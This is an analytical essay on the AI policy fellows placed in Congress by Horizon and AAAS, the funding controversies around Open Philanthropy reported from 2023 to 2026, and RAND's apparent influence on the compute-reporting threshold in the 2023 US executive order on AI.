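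In July 2023 Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act, his main AI bill that year, which would give academic researchers and students access to the computing power and data needed for AI research. According to *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, published by his office, the bill implements many recommendations from the final report of a federal task force, released that January. The bill's content therefore came from a public report, whatever the fellow contributed to turning it into legislative text. It owes little to the literature on catastrophic risk, although it mentions safe and trustworthy AI among its aims. Heinrich, Young, Rounds and the Democrat Cory Booker later had to reintroduce the bill, which Heinrich's office announced in similar terms.

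Sen. Mike Rounds's bills are further still from AI safety. *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*, published by his office, lists the aims of the five bills he put forward in August 2024: to improve AI literacy, make shipyards more efficient, encourage innovation in financial services and improve health care. One bill would set up a central exchange for biomedical data. Another would create regulatory sandboxes, in which financial firms can test AI products under lighter rules. A fellow with a background in AI could have been very useful on any of these, but nothing in the list suggests that concern about human extinction guided the choice of subjects.

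It is even harder to separate the work of Horizon's fellows from that of their colleagues. In the summer of 2023 AAAS sent six AI fellows to the Senate, some of whom had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Heinrich and Rounds each received one, according to *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note by the Washington law firm Akin Gump. Both offices therefore had at least two outside AI specialists that autumn. Technology companies had helped to fund the AAAS group, and Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon fellows. If either senator's views shifted in those months, the two fellows in his office would be equally plausible influences, as would the many executives and researchers the senators were meeting.

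Many of those meetings took place at the AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions that the four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, held in the autumn of 2023. Over the summer they had arranged three briefings for all senators, including the first classified one on AI. They organised the forums by subject, including innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, and privacy and liability. The main session on catastrophic risks was on 6 December, when senators heard experts discuss what Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) called "doomsday scenarios". A session on national security took place the same day. Rounds said afterwards that the group had "five or six" bills in mind.

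The group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for AI policy. The roadmap urged the government to spend billions of dollars on AI but proposed no specific regulation, according to Fortune's *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (2024). It directed the Senate's committees to areas such as worker training, energy use, election disinformation and sexual images of children. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic".

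Three of the four senators behind the roadmap had Horizon fellows in their offices while they were holding the forums. If the fellows were there to win strict rules on dangerous AI, they failed. They may never have tried, as Horizon's stated neutrality would imply, or they may have tried and had little influence against senior staff, lobbyists and the senators' own wish to encourage the industry. The roadmap might also have paid even less attention to safety without them, but only drafts or candid recollections could show that. At the least, the episode counts against the strongest fears about the programme, because placing fellows in the right offices at the right time did not produce the policy that critics expected its funders to want.

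Blumenthal's office is a harder case. His licensing plan, written with Josh Hawley, was the Senate proposal closest to what many AI safety researchers wanted, and his fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. The office would not discuss the fellow's part in the plan. The fellow need not have been the source of the licensing idea, because Sam Altman had already recommended it at the subcommittee's hearing that May. But someone who had seen how a company trains and tests its models could have helped with details that hearings rarely cover, such as what licence applicants should have to disclose. That person would not necessarily have argued the company's case. Zwetsloot has said that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

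Offices have continued to say little about their fellows' work. In August 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His staff did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

### Party and opinion

The offices that have taken fellows lean slightly Republican, nine to six. The think tanks that have taken them range from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Horizon's leadership has also had Republican ties. Cause IQ lists as a board member Michael Kratsios, who was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and became the president's science adviser in the second.

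Party balance is weak evidence about fellows' opinions on AI risk, because the subject does not divide neatly along party lines. Blumenthal and Hawley agreed on licensing, and senators of both parties want to keep advanced chips from China. A programme could place equal numbers of fellows with each party even if they all held the same view of catastrophic risk.

Fellows' published work is more informative. Some have written essays against the apocalyptic arguments associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial causes and has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its recruits. Others have opposed heavy regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner reported both facts in an article that otherwise casts suspicion on Horizon, which makes them easier to believe. It also quoted a person close to the institute who said fellows held a wide range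 of views, including scepticism about effective altruism and export controls. That person may have wanted to protect Horizon. The article gives no numbers, so the published dissenters could be a few members of a group that mostly agrees.

Horizon maintains that it does not screen for ideological alignment, and the essays offer limited support for this. Fellows can still lean towards one view without any screening, because people who think AI will matter enormously are more likely to give up a technology salary to work on it in Washington. Horizon also began by asking for interest in AI's long-term effects, which will have attracted many of these people. A short survey before and after each placement could measure how far fellows' views differ from those of the aides they work beside.

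## The 2023 reports on who paid for AI fellows in Congress

The opinions of Horizon's fellows became a public controversy on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article described a network of researchers, think tanks and government staff that drew on Open Philanthropy's money, with the Horizon fellows as a leading example. The critics Bordelon interviewed thought the fellows' backers stood to gain from the rules Congress was considering. They worried that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from the harms AI already caused, and they expected licensing, which several people in the network had recommended, to shield OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

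### What Politico documented and what it inferred

The placements are the best-supported part of the article, because Bordelon took many of them from Horizon's own website and several host offices confirmed theirs. He found six fellows in Congress, one each with Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

The headline's claim that these advisers "took over Washington" goes well beyond that. Congress has 535 voting members, and two of the six fellows seem to have done little work on AI rules. Young's office told Politico that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focusing on the senator's role on a biotechnology commission. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes money for AI research. Three of the other four, however,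 worked for senators at the centre of the Senate's AI legislation.

Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His evidence was an Open Philanthropy page for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which lists "drafting legislation" among the things congressional fellows do, and photographs of Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows at the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum that September. The page describes the job in general, and the photographs show only that the fellows attended. The inference is reasonable, since some congressional fellows do draft bills, but in the 2018 study of TechCongress only two fellows in ten had worked on one. Bordelon did not name a bill that a Horizon fellow had written or changed.

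His largest claim was that the network was pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda". He had direct evidence for the think tanks, including testimony to Congress and a licensing proposal that a RAND researcher had sent to congressional staff, but nothing comparable for the fellows. The article quotes no fellow, no memo by a fellow and no colleague who had heard a fellow argue about extinction. Its case against them rests on who paid them and who else the same donor paid.

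Other journalists repeated the story less cautiously. Four days later Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, a word Bordelon had not used. She also repeated his mistaken account of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and treated a philanthropist's grants as an industry operation, a sign of "Silicon Valley forces" working on officials from the inside.

### What Open Philanthropy looked for in applicants

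Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon had found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the fellowship did not include the language about shared interests.

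Politico is the only source for the document's wording, but the same preference is stated more strongly in an earlier post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, which the organisers published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. Besides seniority, they wanted "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", which they listed ahead of aptitude for policy work and experience with technology. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Applicants also had to write a short statement on how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals.

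All the fellows working in Washington in October 2023 had applied under this call or its 2022 successor, which asked for alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. This criterion was not quite a test of belief, since someone could think extinction unlikely and still care a good deal about how AI changes society over fifty years. But an applicant who thought catastrophic risk was science fiction, as some of Bordelon's critics did, would have had trouble meeting it. The denial was therefore misleading about the fellows then in office, even if it was accurate about how Horizon planned to choose later ones.

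Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that even before Horizon became independent, his organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". The evidence is compatible with this if contractors chose the fellows, though they would still have been applying criteria published in Open Philanthropy's name.

The disappearance of the language looks less suspicious than Politico made it sound. Horizon was a new organisation with a new website and had no obvious reason to copy its funder's statement of interests. Open Philanthropy has also left its own programme page online, with a note that it no longer runs the fellowship. If Horizon had dropped the criterion when it became independent, saying so would have been a better answer to Politico.

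### Whose money it was

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, made the article's bluntest accusation: "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". If he was right, money should have flowed from AI companies to the fellows. These are the main payments Politico reported between the people and companies involved, along with the grant for the first class of fellows.

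| Year | From | To | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Investors led by OpenAI's Sam Altman | Asana, Moskovitz's software company | $50 million investment |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million grant |
| 2021 | Moskovitz and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million investment |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Fellows and some of their hosts | $2.9 million in grants and costs |

Only the first of these went from someone at an AI company towards Moskovitz, and it was an investment in office software six years before the first fellows started. The rest came from Moskovitz or his foundation. Politico reported no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic to Open Philanthropy or Horizon. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that profiles grant-makers and charities, Horizon says it accepts no corporate funding. That is hard for outsiders to check because some of its later income came from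 donor-advised funds, but as Stretton put it, the charge had the direction of the money wrong.

Moskovitz can still be criticised on the narrower ground that he owned part of Anthropic and could gain from rules that favoured it. He told Politico that any returns would go "entirely" back into his philanthropic work. This removes most of the personal motive, although a profitable stake would still give his foundation more to spend on AI policy.

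The personal ties were closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer Open Philanthropy had put in charge of the fellowship in 2021, sat on Anthropic's board by the time of the article. Levine replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated Open Philanthropy or the people it funded. He may well have been right about their motives, but conflict-of-interest rules usually depend on whether an interest exists, because outsiders can't inspect motives.

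Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI and may still have owned shares in the company, a possibility Bordelon did not pursue. If so, that would have been a more direct conflict of interest than anything in Moskovitz's portfolio.

Stretton proposed that congressional fellows not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. This rule wouldn't depend on anyone's sincerity, but applied evenly it would also stop a physics society from paying a physicist to advise a senator on energy research. Few donors pay for experts in subjects they don't care about. The existing House rule is narrower, since it forbids duties that would benefit the sponsor. Most of the fellows in Politico's article worked in the Senate, which relies mainly on disclosure.

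David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent, and suspected that Horizon existed partly to mask its funder.

The suspicion of masking is weak for the first class of fellows, because Open Philanthropy published a grant record that gives the total and lists the fellows with their host organisations. Much less information was public after Horizon took over. Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz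 and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, so the answer would have been large. Skaggs had a good point about the autumn of 2023, even if nobody had set out to hide anything.

### Would licensing have protected the leading companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that experts paid by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licensing that only a few companies could handle. Levine disagreed, writing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, "like OpenAI and Anthropic", but not start-ups or independent researchers.

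The disagreement depends on which competitors one has in mind. Suppose a licence costs $10 million and a company needs one only for models above a compute threshold. A start-up building small models pays nothing, as Levine said. A leading company that spends $1 billion training a model adds 1 percent to its costs, while a challenger that spends $100 million on its first large model adds 10 percent. Licensing would then not harm small companies, but it would make it harder for one of them to catch up. Levine and Raji could both be right, and a senator who wanted more competition among the largest developers would have reason to side with Raji.

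OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If people close to Moskovitz were using licensing to help Anthropic, they had chosen a policy that one of its founders publicly rejected. Companies sometimes benefit from rules they oppose, but Clark's opposition makes the commercial explanation less likely than the obvious one, that people who feared catastrophic risk wanted companies to need government permission for dangerous models.

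The network also did not get its way. By spring 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a lobbying campaign that presented AI as a business opportunity and strict safety rules as a benefit to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, who then chaired the House's AI task force, publicly opposed licences after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. If the six fellows in Congress were trying to secure licensing, they faced opposition from some of the richest companies in the world.

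### Present harms and a limited supply of attention

Raji also feared that lawmakers who concentrated on extinction would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so he had his own agenda to defend, but his argument about Congress is serious. He said that Congress deals with technology in short bursts, and that people working on AI had a sense that "we get one shot" before it moved on.

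The replies came mostly from think tanks. A RAND spokesperson said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that some of its researchers emphasise harms already happening. These replies are fair descriptions of research institutions, which can hire more researchers, but they don't address Venkatasubramanian's concern that Congress has limited time.

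Congress's later actions are better evidence, and they give his fear little support. The Senate's forums and its 2024 roadmap covered present harms as well as catastrophe. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, addresses one of those harms by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requiring platforms to remove them. Congress has still not enacted licensing for advanced AI. If fear of extinction had crowded out everything else, Congress would more likely have passed licensing than a law on intimate images.

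Raji and her allies also had some access to Congress. She attended the September forum, and later that month groups including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji still thought her side was far behind in money and organisation, and the grants Politico listed support her point about money.

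The House Science Committee's reply suggests how much an office influences what its fellow works on. A spokesperson said the committee's Horizon fellow worked under policy staff on committee priorities, which included "promoting innovation and American competitiveness". A fellow who cared about extinction could have found ways to raise it, but only between other assignments.

### The companies that paid for AAAS fellows

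Levine and Zwetsloot had both defended Horizon by pointing out that other organisations, including AAAS, also paid for technology fellows in Congress. Seven weeks later Politico reported that the six AI fellows AAAS had placed in Senate offices, including Chuck Schumer's, were funded partly by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which summarised Politico's report of 3 December 2023, AAAS put the companies' share at about 35 percent of the programme's operating funds, roughly the cost of two of the six fellows. Foundations, non-profits and individual donors supplied the rest. Google and OpenAI had not previously funded an AAAS technology programme.

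The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, over dinner in July, and within weeks AAAS had decided to send six AI specialists to Congress before the end of the year. Mundie told Politico it was a personal initiative he had not discussed with any company he worked for. He had mentioned it to "friends", who decided for themselves whether to support it, and he gave a small sum himself. AAAS's chief program officer said the companies had no influence over whom it hired or where fellows went, though she agreed that such a group of funders was unusual.

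The table compares the two arrangements as they stood in late 2023.

| | Horizon fellows | AAAS's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | None known | About 35 percent |
| Funders' financial interest in AI rules | Indirect, through Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic | Direct |
| Funders' stated aim | Managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology | Helping Congress to understand and regulate AI |
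| Influence over selection | Open Philanthropy's priorities were among the criteria | None, according to AAAS |
| Influence over placement | None, according to Horizon; fellows and offices chose each other | None, according to AAAS |
| What the programme told Politico about its funding | Would not give the funder's current share | Gave the companies' combined share |

The AAAS programme had the plainer financial conflict, because companies that Congress was thinking of regulating paid part of the salaries of people who advised senators on regulation. Stretton criticised both programmes, but AAAS was more open about the money, and nobody produced evidence that its funders had asked for fellows who shared their outlook. Which report should have troubled a reader more depends on whether they worry more about corporate profit, the concern raised by the December report, or shared ideology, the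 concern raised by the October one. The October report drew on a larger network of grants and personal ties, which may be why it has shaped the later debate more.

Both programmes denied that funders controlled placements, and the denials are believable because host offices choose whom they accept. A funder has the most influence when choosing the fellows' field. Open Philanthropy and Mundie each decided that Congress should have more specialists in AI, rather than in housing or antibiotics, and they got them within months. An office that gets a free AI fellow is more likely to take up AI. Controlling which fellow goes to which senator would add fairly little to that influence.

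The AAAS programme continued after the criticism. Wood (2025) reported for the University of Texas at San Antonio that AAAS chose the computer engineer Guenevere Chen and five other AI fellows from more than 230 candidates for congressional posts lasting until August 2026.

### The 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration took up the criticism of Moskovitz's network for a different purpose. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) dates this change to the middle of that month. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI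 meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a White House effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The campaign has not obviously worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began.

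The critics in Politico's 2023 reporting mostly wanted tougher rules for AI companies, and they accused Moskovitz's network of steering Congress towards rules that would suit the largest ones. The 2026 critics wanted fewer rules and accused the same network of trying to hold the industry back. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, made that accusation in a Fox News article on 15 September. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a Stanford student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated" campaign for a slowdown by a "sprawling network", the phrase Politico had used three years earlier. Both accusations rely on Moskovitz's grants as evidence. The grants show that he wanted people who worried about AI to have influence in Washington, but they can't show that the rules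 would have both helped and hindered the leading companies.

The attacks in 2026 were aimed mainly at Moskovitz, the effective altruism movement and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and fellows were a side issue. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports a new line of attack on Amodei by the president's allies. Still, the attacks could affect fellows more than the 2023 article did. In 2023 a senator could answer Politico's questions by saying that senior staff supervised the fellow. A Pentagon office that wanted a Horizon fellow after September 2026 would have to justify the choice to a secretary who had publicly denounced the movement that Horizon's first funder belonged to. Fellows would be associated with effective altruism even if they reject it, as some of Horizon's have done in print.

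The effect should show up in 2027. Horizon planned to make most offers to its next class by the end of November 2026, according to Binghamton University, and those fellows will look for hosts in the spring. So far Republican offices have taken slightly more of its congressional fellows than Democratic offices have. A sharp fall in the Republican share, or in placements at the Pentagon, would suggest that the campaign had made the fellows harder to place.

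### The Austin trip and the rules on disclosure

Outside money also reaches the aides who write AI bills through industry-funded trips. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit whose parent organisation lobbies for technology companies, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they spent three days visiting technology companies, among them Dell, Google and Nvidia, and meeting their executives over briefings and meals (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chaired their party's AI task force.

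Four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and would bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years. Blocking state rules was a priority of the institute's parent organisation, which praised the draft. A 269-page bill takes more than four days to write, so the trip can't have been the source of the main provisions, though the timing looks bad. The details in Shaw's report also don't fully support its headline. The aides Shaw describes worked for a subcommittee and for other members, and nothing shows which of them worked on the draft.

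The trip is a clearer case of funders' interests than either fellowship, though. The sponsor's parent organisation was lobbying on the same bill that the travellers' offices would have to consider, and the travellers already held senior, permanent jobs. A fellow starts with much less authority and has to earn colleagues' trust, but stays for a year, which leaves more time to change minds than three days in Austin.

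Neither chamber seems to have changed its rules on fellows in response to the 2023 reports. The changes since then have been voluntary and small. Horizon now says that it takes no corporate money. TechCongress says in a job advert on Diversify Tech that its safeguards go "well beyond" the congressional ethics rules for fellowships, which implies that those rules demand little.

A modest reform would be to ask who funds the organisation that pays the fellow. Senate supervisors already report the source of a fellow's salary, but a form that names only the immediate payer can leave out the original donor. As early as its terms for the first class, Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows through a think tank or partner organisation. A line on the form for the payer's largest funders would have revealed Open Philanthropy's funding of Horizon and the five companies' funding of AAAS months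 before Politico did. It would not have identified the people who funded Horizon through donor-advised grants in 2024, and the attacks of 2026 have given such donors a new reason to stay anonymous.

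## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023, seventeen days after Politico's article on the Horizon fellows, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to report to the government on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By December the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, was answering questions about how much of the order its staff had written. The reporting rule is a good one to trace to its source because readers can look for its threshold, legal basis and list of duties in earlier proposals.

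### What the rule covered

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to describe their plans for training any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously endanger security or public health. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they were protecting the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not require a licence to train or release a model.

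The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds of training. Assume that each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for a leading AI chip of the time. A company with 10,000 of them crosses the threshold after ten million seconds:

10,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^26 operations

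A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous training to reach the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take more than three years. The order's threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, equivalent to about 100,000 such chips, which could reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, which the company with 10,000 chips would pass in under three hours.

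When *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared the following February, no publicly known model had crossed the general threshold, although one seemed to have crossed the biological threshold. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if the largest model of 2023 took a quarter of 10^26 operations, its successors would cross the general threshold in about a year.

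### Proposals in print before the order

In the Senate in March 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, suggested tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners do with it (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). On 19 April, he recommended to an Armed Services subcommittee that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, be used to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). His threshold for a training run was 10^27 "bit operations", a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers used. At 16 bits per number, a common format for training, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

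Others were publishing similar ideas that spring. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced a list by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). Muehlhauser wanted the government to track advanced chips and require a licence for bringing large numbers of them together. In May the White House science office asked the public for ideas on AI policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, replied in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that developers should report training runs above a threshold and that sellers of computing power should check the identity of their largest customers. In July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) sent recommendations on the most advanced models in its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023).

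The fullest argument for a threshold also appeared in July, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that developers of the most capable models register with the government and report on their work. Its 24 authors included staff of GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In an appendix, they gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold and estimated that such a run would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. A company knows before it starts training whether it will cross such a threshold, and any company that can afford to cross it can also afford to comply. The paper also acknowledged that as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly dangerous models. Someone could also take a published model from below the threshold and train it further.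 The paper made no definite recommendation on a threshold.

On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that security rules could apply above 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

| Date in 2023 | Source | Threshold for a training run | Threshold for a cluster | Consequence |
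|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny | About 6 × 10^25 operations, at 16 bits | 1,000 chips | Reports under the Defense Production Act |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26, as an example | — | Registration and reports, possibly licensing |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 | 10,000 chips | Reports on clusters; security rules and outside assessment for models |
| 30 October | Executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 chips | Reports under the Defense Production Act |

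The matching 10^26 threshold is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wanted a round figure that exempted every existing model would probably have arrived at the same number. The use of the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence, because Matheny had proposed using that law to get reports on clusters, training runs and models six months before Biden did so. This is not proof either, since a president who wants information from companies without a new statute has few laws to choose from. The biological threshold is in none of the earlier proposals in the table. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left specialised biological models to other rules, so someone must have added the threshold later, perhaps during the drafting.

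### Matheny and Alstott

Matheny had spent much of his career in government. He ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for US intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank later known for its research on chips. He then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and left in 2022 to lead RAND. Alstott had managed research on AI and biosecurity at IARPA. He worked with Matheny in both White House offices and joined RAND, also in 2022.

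On the day of Matheny's April testimony, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

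Alstott shared his plan with about 40 congressional staff without publishing it or holding a post in Congress, where six Horizon fellows were working that October. A document that a busy aide reads once has far less influence than a colleague who is there all year, but it is quick and cheap, and an author who has worked in the White House gets attention that most researchers don't.

Matheny told senators that "we need a licensing regime", according to *Certified Safe* (2024). In August 2023, GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) reported his proposal that a federal regulator track and license large concentrations of AI chips. Alstott testified in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and the other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

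Open Philanthropy funded some of RAND's work in these months. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It added $10.5 million in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and $2.5 million the next year. Part of the October gift went to a technology policy training programme.

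Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The timing partly supports him, because Matheny had asked for the tracking of AI hardware in March, before the first of these grants. Muehlhauser recommended the October grant, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* says the grant-maker was impressed by Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET. Open Philanthropy more likely chose people who already agreed with it than paid them to change their minds, but the money could still have led them to do more of this work.

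Matheny gained another tie to the industry in September 2023, when he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee" and said that RAND had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest. The reporting rule added to Anthropic's paperwork and gave it no obvious advantage.

### RAND's part in the drafting

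About a week before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed" both the latest export controls and a "key executive action" due from the White House within days. The Washington Examiner quoted the remark two years later. He had some reason to make his staff feel influential, and "informed" could mean anything from an official reading a RAND report to RAND writing the text.

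Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, summarised Politico's mid-December 2023 report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). By his account, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and others there had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since RAND could have made its initial recommendations by sending draft wording that officials later rewrote.

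RAND defended the work as its normal business. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday as saying that RAND does research and shares "that research, analysis and expertise with policymakers". VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre on biological and technological threats, as saying that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it, though he could not speak for Alstott. He also pointed out that AI companies had promised the White House to secure their model weights months before his centre's report on the subject, so that part of the order need not have come from RAND.

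Cruz, who opposed the order, accused RAND of an "outsized role" and claimed that the order included all six recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. He wrote this less than two months before an election in which Biden's vice-president was the Democratic candidate. Of the AI recommendations, only the first entered the order roughly as Alstott put it. Alstott had asked for the government to receive reports on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and the order required them at about ten times that size. He had wanted security rules for models above 10^26 operations, but companies only had to describe the security they had. He had also wanted independent assessors, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models, but companies only had to pass on their own test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the same point about the order, but adds that the reporting duty still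 pressed companies to test and secure their models, because otherwise they would look irresponsible.

Alstott's September testimony to the Senate could resemble the order for more than one reason. If he was sending drafts to the White House over the summer, he would naturally have recommended much the same things to the Senate. He may equally have known what officials were planning and shaped his testimony to support it. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence of RAND's influence, because it came before the White House had asked the public for ideas.

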